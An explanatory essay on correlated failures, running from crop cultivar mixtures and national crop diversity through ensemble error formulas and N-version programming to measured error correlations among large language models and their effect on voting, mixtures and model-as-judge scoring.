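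As with mixtures of species, these gains are relative to the average cultivar, not the best one. If an equal mixture of two wheats yields 3.5% more than their average, it beats the better wheat only when that wheat yields less than about 7% more than the other. *Overyielding of maize cultivar mixtures* reports a two-year trial in which mixtures yielded 3.1% more than the average monoculture, but no more than the best cultivar each year.

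In *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures*, mixtures yielded about the same as monocultures on average but varied less, even though both mixtures included a cultivar with highly variable yields. However, Yang, Surigaoge and colleagues note in *Crop cultivar mixtures stabilize productivity* that other studies have found positive, neutral and negative effects on year-to-year stability. *Cultivar mixtures increase stability and productivity over time* (2025) links steadier yields to cultivars that respond differently to changing conditions, as the insurance hypothesis predicts.

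### Crop diversity across a country

A country can also diversify by growing different crops in different fields. In 2019, Delphine Renard and David Tilman used records of 176 crops in 91 countries from 1961 to 2010 to find years in which the combined yield of all a country's crops fell by at least 25%. The University of Minnesota's *Stabilizing nations’ food production through crop diversity* reports that such falls happened about once every eight years in some of the least diverse countries and about once a century in some of the most diverse. At those rates, if years are independent, the chance of at least one such fall in a decade is 74% in the first group and 10% in the second.

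Renard and Tilman measured diversity by the effective number of crops, which depends on how evenly they share the land. For crops with shares pᵢ of the harvested area, it is

Effective number of crops = exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten crops with equal areas count as ten, but if one crop covers 82% of the land and the other nine cover 2% each, they count as only 2.4.

In a 2020 response in *Nature*, Egli and his colleagues argued that crop diversity steadies the harvest through asynchrony, meaning that the yields of different crops rise and fall at different times. The University of Göttingen, where one of them worked, reports that asynchrony is declining worldwide. Asynchrony is a more direct measure than diversity of what steadies the total harvest, but a government can choose which crops to encourage more easily than it can control how their yields will correlate.

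*Complementary mechanisms stabilize national food production* (Mahaut, Violle and Renard, 2021) found that the average stability of individual crops had twice as strong an effect on the stability of national food production as asynchrony did, with both weighted by area. Crop diversity stabilized production mainly by increasing asynchrony among the most widely grown crops, while a more variable climate reduced asynchrony. The model explained 87% of the variation in national stability, which is unsurprising given the identity that links a total's CV to φ and the CVs of its parts.

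TABLE, a platform for research on food systems, describes an extension to 131 countries and the years 1961–2020 in which crop diversity had a stronger stabilizing effect in countries with more land. The arrangement of the crops may also matter, since Egli, Mehrabi and Seppelt found that crop diversity helped less in landscapes where the same crop filled large patches.

All these studies compare countries that differ in wealth, climate and farming methods as well as in their crops, so a country that diversified might not gain as much as the comparison suggests. National diversity also doesn't stop an epidemic within a crop, though it limits the share of the total harvest that the epidemic can destroy. If maize supplies 30% of a country's calories and blight destroys 16% of the maize, the country loses about 5% of its calories.

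### Why farmers and seed firms choose uniformity

A uniform crop ripens all at once, suits machines and gives buyers a consistent product. Farmers in Yunnan could separate their two rices because they harvested by hand, which would be impractical on a large mechanised farm. Some farmers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States compromise by mixing wheats that they can harvest and sell together, according to PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides. Borg and colleagues note that advisory services do not encourage mixtures and that farmers lack general rules for choosing which cultivars to combine.

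Even well-informed farmers may choose more uniformity than is good for them as a group. Suppose a popular hybrid earns $20 more per hectare each year than the alternatives. If every farm in a region grows it, an epidemic strikes one year in twenty and costs $300 per hectare. If only half the farms grow it, the disease never spreads far enough to do harm.

| Farms growing the popular hybrid | Extra income per hectare for those farms | Average over all farms |
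|---|---|---|
| All | $20 − $15 = $5 | $5 |
| Half | $20 | $10 |

The region does better when half the farms grow something else. But each of those farms could earn $20 more by switching to the popular hybrid, and one farm's switch hardly changes the risk of an epidemic. If they all switch for this reason, every farm grows the hybrid and earns only $5 extra. Each farmer keeps the whole gain from switching, but the added risk falls mostly on other farms. Consumers also share the loss, since prices rise when a large part of the crop fails, as they did in 1970.

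Seed firms face a similar incentive. A firm that kept removing tassels by hand before 1970 would have paid for the extra labour itself, while much of the benefit from slower spread of disease would have gone to its competitors' customers.

Farmers in 1970 could compare hybrids by name and yield, but they could not tell from either how much of the national crop had the same cytoplasm. To find that out, someone would have had to combine the breeding records of competing firms. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) warned that the products of a few major breeding programmes covered entire continents.

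## How the error of a group of models depends on their differences

AI models can share a weakness, as the American maize hybrids of 1970 did, and this limits the benefit of combining the models. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging their predictions or taking a majority vote.

### Averaging predictions

Suppose three models predict tomorrow's temperature as 19, 22 and 25 °C, and it turns out to be 20. The models' squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. The average prediction is 22, which has a squared error of 4. The difference, 6, equals the average squared distance of the three predictions from their mean (the average of 9, 0 and 9).

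Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that this holds for any averaged prediction:

Squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − average squared spread around the group's prediction

They called the last term the ambiguity, which measures how much the members disagree. To derive the result, let qᵢ be the prediction of model i, q̄ the average prediction and y the true value.

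1. Split each model's error into two parts: qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).
2. Squaring this gives (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y).
3. Average over the models. The last term vanishes, because departures from a mean add up to zero.
4. The average squared error therefore equals the ambiguity plus the group's squared error, and subtracting the ambiguity from both sides gives the result.

The ambiguity is never negative, so the group's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of its members. It can be higher than the best member's, as in this example, where the first model has a squared error of 1. A mixture of grasses can likewise yield more than the average monoculture but less than the best one.

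The formula seems to recommend disagreement, but a change that makes models disagree more usually changes their errors too. Here are four sets of predictions for the same day:

| Predictions | Average prediction | Average squared error | Ambiguity | Squared error of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, 22, 25 | 22 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 16, 22, 28 | 22 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 13, 22, 25 | 20 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
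| 19, 22, 31 | 24 | 42 | 26 | 16 |

In the second row, the models disagree four times as much as in the first, but the group is no more accurate. The last two rows have the same ambiguity, but in one the new error offsets the others and the group is exactly right, while in the other it adds to them. Extra disagreement helps only if the average squared error rises by less than the ambiguity does.

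Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks to reproduce a simple function from 200 examples, and withheld a different set of examples from each network. Withholding examples should make the networks disagree more, but it also leaves each with less to learn from. Withholding 40 examples gave about the same group error as withholding none. In other versions of the experiment, the relationship between the number withheld and the error took almost any form.

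Ambiguity is still useful because measuring it doesn't require the right answers. The group's squared error can't be negative, so the members' average squared error must be at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some of the models are wrong. Models that agree can also be wrong. For example, three models that all predict 25 °C have an ambiguity of zero and a squared error of 25. In a second experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby chose new training examples where their networks disagreed most, and the group learned faster than it did from random examples.

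### What more models can't remove

A model trained on a different sample of data would make different predictions. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, therefore analysed the error an ensemble can expect in terms of bias, variance, covariance and noise. Leaving out noise in the quantity being predicted, which no ensemble can reduce, the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining's *Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition* gives the formula for T models as

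Expected squared error = (average bias)² + (1/T) × average variance + (1 − 1/T) × average covariance

A model's bias is the gap between its average prediction, over many possible trainings, and the truth. The variance and covariance describe how the models' predictions change from one training to another. These two terms are the same as in Markowitz's formula for a portfolio with equal holdings.

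The table assumes that every model has a bias of 2 °C and a variance of 9, and that each pair has a covariance of 3.

| Number of models | Bias term | Variance term | Covariance term | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.45 | 2.85 | 7.3 |
| No limit | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Adding models removes only the variance term. The shared bias and the covariance remain, so the expected squared error can't fall below 7. Covariance limits the steadiness of a meadow's total in the same way, but bias has no counterpart there because the total has no correct value to match. If every model predicts 22 °C for a day that reaches 20 °C, and still does so each time it is retrained, the ensemble is perfectly stable but always wrong by 2 degrees. Neither its stability nor the agreement among its models would reveal the error.

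Combining different kinds of model can reduce bias if their biases differ. For example, two models with biases of +2 and −2 have an average bias of zero. Combining many retrained copies of one kind of model doesn't reduce bias, because every copy has the same bias.

### Voting

Many models choose a category instead of predicting a number, and the group can then take a majority vote. If five models each err in 20% of cases, and their errors are independent, at least three of them are wrong together in 5.8% of cases:

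10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If a common cause makes all five models fail together in 10% of cases, and each model still errs in 20% of cases overall, then each errs independently in one ninth of the remaining 90% of cases. The majority is wrong in about 1.2% of those remaining cases, so the group's total error is 10% + 0.9 × 1.2%, or about 11%.

| Number of models | Group error, independent failures | Group error, common cause in 10% of cases |
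|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% |

If the models fail independently, going from five models to eleven removes about four-fifths of the remaining errors. With the common cause of failure, it removes less than a tenth, and adding more models can never bring the error below 10%.

### When disagreement hurts a vote

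Disagreement never increases the squared error of an average if the members' own errors stay the same, but it can make a vote worse. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, showed why for questions with two possible answers. If the majority is right, each dissenting vote is an error that does no harm. If the majority is wrong, each dissenting vote is a correct answer that does no good. They called these good and bad diversity:

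Group error = average individual error − good diversity + bad diversity

Each term is the average share of members who dissent from the majority. Good diversity counts only the cases where the majority is right, and bad diversity counts only the cases where it is wrong.

The table shows three ways the right and wrong answers of three models could be distributed over ten questions. In every row, each model answers six questions correctly. The first two rows are Brown and Kuncheva's best and worst cases.

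| All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, good diversity is 0.3, because on nine of the ten questions one of the three models dissents, and the group error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the second row, bad diversity is 0.2 and the group error is 0.6, which is higher than the error of any of its members.

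The groups in the last two rows can have the same correlation between the errors of every pair of models, about 0.17, yet one group is wrong three times as often as the other. The accuracy of a vote therefore depends on the accuracy of each model, the correlations between pairs of models' errors, and also whether the errors fall on questions where enough other models are right to outvote them.

This makes diversity hard to measure. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten measures and found none more successful than the others. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* disputes earlier findings that such measures have no clear link to accuracy.

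Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explained why averaging and voting behave so differently. They started from the loss, the formula that scores a prediction against the truth, and showed that for many losses

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

The bias here is measured in the same units as the loss, so for squared error it is the squared gap. The formula again omits a noise term. For squared error, diversity is the expected ambiguity. If the models are all of the same kind, it equals (1 − 1/T) × (variance − covariance). The five models in the temperature table have a diversity of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which lowers the expected error from 13 to 8.2.

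The result holds only when predictions are combined in a way that matches the loss. For squared error, this is the ordinary average. For cross-entropy, a common score for probability forecasts, it is a normalized geometric mean. This combines forecasts of 0.70 and 0.97 into about 0.90, while the ordinary average gives 0.835.

This formula always subtracts diversity, but Wood and colleagues reject the common advice to maximise it, because bias and variance may rise with it. In one of their experiments, small neural networks that classified handwritten digits disagreed more than larger networks did, but the group of larger networks was more accurate because its members were better. In an earlier simulation by Brown and Kuncheva, voting added more to the members' accuracy when they were barely better than chance, but a group of more accurate members still made fewer errors.

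No such formula exists when error is measured by counting wrong answers. Wood and colleagues proved that the effect of diversity on this count depends on what the right answers are, however the group combines its members' answers. An engineer who has only the models' answers can measure how much they disagree, but can't tell whether the disagreement helps.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

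Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors before AI researchers did. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes the majority output. Engineers used pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling. The case for this method relied on the assumption that versions written independently would fail independently.

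In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

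Six of the versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when the expected number was less than one.

Redundancy would still have helped. Suppose a system used three of the versions, picked at random, and failed whenever at least two of them did. Based on the published counts, it would have failed on about 37 tests in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have been more than 600-fold. No more than eight versions ever failed on the same test, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time, though few projects could afford 27 versions.

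Some of the shared faults came from reasonable but mistaken ideas. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so a single course or teacher can't explain them.

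Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Their versions were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The finding shows that engineers can't calculate the reliability of N-version programming by multiplying failure rates, but not that the method is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm the independence this calculation requires in the most critical systems, where failures must be extremely rare.

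### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that fail on a given input. For two versions picked at random,

Probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

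Independence would give only the first term, so the versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard. If every input causes 1% of versions to fail, two versions fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If 2% of inputs cause half of all versions to fail and the rest cause no failures, a single version still fails 1% of the time, but two fail together on 0.5% of inputs, 50 times as often.

In one of their hypothetical examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. The system would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five.

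Adding versions makes a wrong majority less likely on inputs where less than half of all versions fail, and more likely on inputs where more than half fail. As the number of versions grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all versions fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. This is why the failure rate in the earlier voting example could not fall below 10%.

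The best number of versions can therefore be finite. Suppose each model errs in 20% of all cases but in 60% of the hardest tenth. A group of five errs in 9.5% of cases, a group of eleven in 7.8%, and a group of 101 in 9.8%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number was seven.

The variance of θ can't be negative, so versions drawn at random from one population of programmers can't, on average, fail together less often than independent versions would. A particular pair might do better if the two versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers might need to look for common causes of failure and design against them, as hardware engineers do, rather than rely on chance to make versions different. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the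 versions more alike.

Cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that large language models have made programs much cheaper to write and people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If one language model writes all the versions, they come from a single population of programs. On Eckhardt and Lee's account, if most of the programs this model would write fail on an input, the majority of the versions will still fail on it, however many the model produces.

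## Correlated errors among large language models

A large language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions or write programs. Combining models from different developers avoids the faults of any single model only if the models fail on different questions. Measurements suggest they often fail on the same questions, though flaws in the tests may inflate some of the figures.

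### Many decision-makers, one model

Researchers worried about shared models before they could measure how similar different models were. According to *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that relying on common algorithmic advice can benefit each user while making society worse off. This reliance is usually called algorithmic monoculture.

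Suppose each firm's recruiters wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, while a screening program wrongly rejects 10%. Any firm that switches to the program makes fewer mistakes. But if a good applicant applies to three firms whose recruiters err independently, the probability that all three reject her is 0.8%. If all three use the same program, that probability is 10%. The popular maize hybrid likewise benefited each farmer who planted it while increasing the risk they shared.

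*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern about applicants whom every employer rejects partly to Bommasani and colleagues (2022), who also studied whether models with shared components give correlated outputs. It also cites Peng and Garg's counterargument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more power to choose among them.

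### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If their accuracy stays the same but they are both wrong on 6% of questions, they fail together six times as often, while the share of matching results rises by only 10 percentage points, to 92%.

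Error consistency, an earlier measure, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56. For two equally accurate models, it equals the correlation between their errors.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, but whether wrong answers match can affect the result of a vote. If two of five models are right, the right answer gets the most votes when the other three each choose a different wrong option, but loses when all three choose the same one.

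Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that separates these cases. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has k options, independent models would agree at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).
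3. Subtract this chance agreement from the observed agreement, and divide the result by 1 minus the chance agreement.

If two models each have an accuracy of 0.8 (a = b = 0.8) on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

### Accurate models share more of their errors

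Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They applied it to two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models on common tests.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if models pick wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

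Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard with data on architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike on both benchmarks they used.

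This similarity affects how models mark each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that this happens partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

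Similarity also reduces what one model can learn from another. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved more on tasks where they had initially differed more from the weaker ones. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the gap in accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each of 20 firms interviews the quarter of applicants that it ranks highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. That 20% does not measure shared error, though, because some of those applicants may have suited the job poorly. If every firm ranked applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would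 get no interview.

### When the answer key is wrong

Random choice among the wrong options is a lenient baseline for correlated errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive, and people might fall for it too.

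Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and the models' real errors are independent and fall at random among the wrong options.

| Real error rate of each model | Same answer when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 0.02 |
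| 10% | 73% | 0.19 |

If the answer key were perfect, the two models would give the same answer to 33% of the questions they both get wrong and have a CAPA of 0, whatever their accuracy. A few errors in the answer key can therefore make accurate models look more alike than less accurate ones, even if no two models share a real error.

Both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used draw on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched its data to a re-annotation of 5,984 MMLU questions that had flagged 374 of them (6.25%), though a flagged question does not necessarily have a wrong answer in the key. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), errors in the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappear in benchmarks built from it. Wrong answer keys probably explain part of the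 trend with accuracy, but measuring how much would require repeating the analysis on corrected questions.

### Newer models and different developers

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, three Gemini models and five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model judged which of two responses was better. The table gives the results for 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The effective number of judges is calculated with the same formula as the effective number of parts in a meadow.

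| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.705 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.882 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.933 |
| All eleven | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.915 |

GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the eight weaker judges gave a much higher effective number, but the majority vote of all eleven was less accurate than that of the three.

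Wrong labels could explain much of the correlation on RewardBench. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would have an error correlation of 0.43. For judges with a measured accuracy of 66%, it would be only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change in the correlation, but they did this for the small models, where we should expect little change.

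The error correlation in their second data set, 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, is harder to explain this way. GPT, Claude and Grok had an average accuracy of 0.71 and an error correlation of 0.60. Even if a fifth of the labels were wrong, independent judges with that accuracy would have an error correlation of only 0.38. The three models' majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, which is below their average accuracy. But the labels record human preferences, so some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the models consistently disagree with the labellers.

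Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors less than one might hope. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images, and Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 15 language models from nine providers.

| Comparison | Correlation within a family or developer | Correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
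| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Chen, four easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Numerical estimates avoid some of the problems of multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty estimates carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more similar within a model family than between families.

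Forecasts of real events gave still higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But errors can be correlated even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters both correctly say so. Both forecasts are 30 points too low when an event happens and 70 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither forecaster could have done better.

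*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found much more independence between one pair of models. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 over 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. The study measured how far responses departed from a standard of fidelity rather than whether answers were right, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from other studies. They do suggest that a buyer should measure the correlation between a particular pair of models instead of assuming it is high.

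### Questions that every model gets wrong

As the voting examples showed, pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails. Chen therefore counted the questions that every model in a group got wrong. The groups ranged from 18 models for programming to 67 for mathematics.

| Test | Questions | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
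| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on questions that every model gets wrong. In mathematics, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail on the same 2.1% of questions, less than half the observed rate. The counts are small, so a few errors in the answer key or in grading could change the rates noticeably.

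The last two rows show how multiple choice can hide gaps in knowledge that the models share. When the 79 free-response questions appeared in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each of them right. With dozens of models guessing among a few options, at least one will usually be correct.

Combining models may not help even when one of them has the right answer. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Chen trained programs to pick the best model for each question, but these did almost no better than always using the best single model.

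### Similar ideas and similar wording

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers measure how similar the responses are instead. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored similarity with a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

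Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that responses to unrelated requests are the wrong comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, they found that 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

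In their own test with 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river comparison in 80.5% of responses and many other comparisons less often. They found that changing the instructions made the responses more varied.

Texts can be worded alike without reflecting similar thinking. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike in its literal text, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches converged. Similarly, a thousand poems can all call time a river without sharing the kind of error that would make a vote give the wrong answer.

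### A mixture of models or repeated samples of one

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. A user who wants six answers could therefore ask six models once each or ask the best model six times.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) supported mixing models. Several open models proposed answers and another model merged them, and the merged answers beat GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4-based judge compares responses with reference answers. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Li, Lin and colleagues compared proposals from six models with six proposals from the best of them, using the same model to merge them in both cases.

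| Source of the proposals | Average score of those models alone | Score after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 37.3 | 59.1 |
| Best of the six, sampled six times | 53.1 | 65.7 |

Merging added 22 points for the mixture and 13 for the repeated samples, but the mixture started 16 points lower. Its larger gain may not come entirely from differences among its members, because the merging model could also have discarded the weakest proposals.

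Mixing models involves a trade-off between quality and difference, because a mixture has less correlated errors but must include some models that are worse than the best one. Across more than 70 combinations on each of three benchmarks, Li and colleagues found that both quality and difference improved the result, and that quality had the stronger effect on all three.

The Fermi problems give a rough idea of how much quality is worth giving up for diversity. Thirty estimates from a single model carried as much information as about 1.08 independent ones, compared with 1.65 for estimates from different models. If we ignore bias, a mixture of models is more precise than repeated samples of the best model only as long as the average error variance of its members is less than about 1.5 times (1.65/1.08) that of the best model.

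Results slightly favour mixing models when their accuracies are similar. Chen took six models with accuracies between 0.74 and 0.865 and compared three samples from the mixture with three from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples from the same model. The mixture beat the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics, where the correlation between models was 0.59, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

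Chen instead combined every trio from the 15 models, regardless of accuracy. A simple majority vote scored an average of 2 points below the trio's best member on the easier tests and 10 points below on the harder one.

Li and colleagues had a less clear result with two models that scored 66.2% and 66.4% on MMLU. Three proposals from each model gave 70.7%, which was better than six from the first (69.0%) but not six from the second (71.3%).

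Weighting the models can also help. In one test in *Best-of-∞* (2025), with an unlimited number of samples, the best-weighted mixture answered 93.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. Most mixtures gain less, and learning the weights requires questions with known answers. With only five such questions, the weighted mixture did about as well as the best single model.

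None of these results fully settles which option is better for the same money. Li and colleagues matched the number of proposals, but one model's answers can cost several times as much as another's. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares ensembles at equal training budgets. It uses formulas relating a model's error to its size and training data, and concludes that beyond some scale, several smaller models do better than one large one. This is a theoretical result about models trained for the purpose, so it may not apply to a user choosing among existing products.

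### Where the shared errors come from

The best-demonstrated causes of correlated errors are features of the tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, sampled one model's answers independently for each question and found no detectable tendency for the model to get particular questions wrong together. Such a tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. Changing the seed, the prompt or the order of the options would distinguish such patterns from shared gaps in knowledge.

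Common descent is another well-supported cause. Kim and colleagues found that when a Llama model for images and text and a related text-only Llama model both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Agreement was even higher, at 99.87%, between a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. This suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one.

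Researchers have some evidence against two other explanations. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common method for teaching models which responses are better, and the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That method alone seems unlikely to explain the high correlation among the strongest models, although developers use it on a much larger scale. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of the tendency for more accurate models to make more similar errors, and that a different architecture might not be enough to make models differ.

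The remaining candidates are plausible but mostly untested:

- **Training data:** developers may collect much of the same text, including the same mistakes.
- **Distillation:** a developer may train one model on another's outputs, either deliberately or because the web now contains so much text written by models.
- **Benchmarks:** developers who all tune their models to do well on the same tests may make the models more alike.
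- **Suppliers and tools:** two developers may buy training examples from the same firm, or their models may rely on the same search engine.

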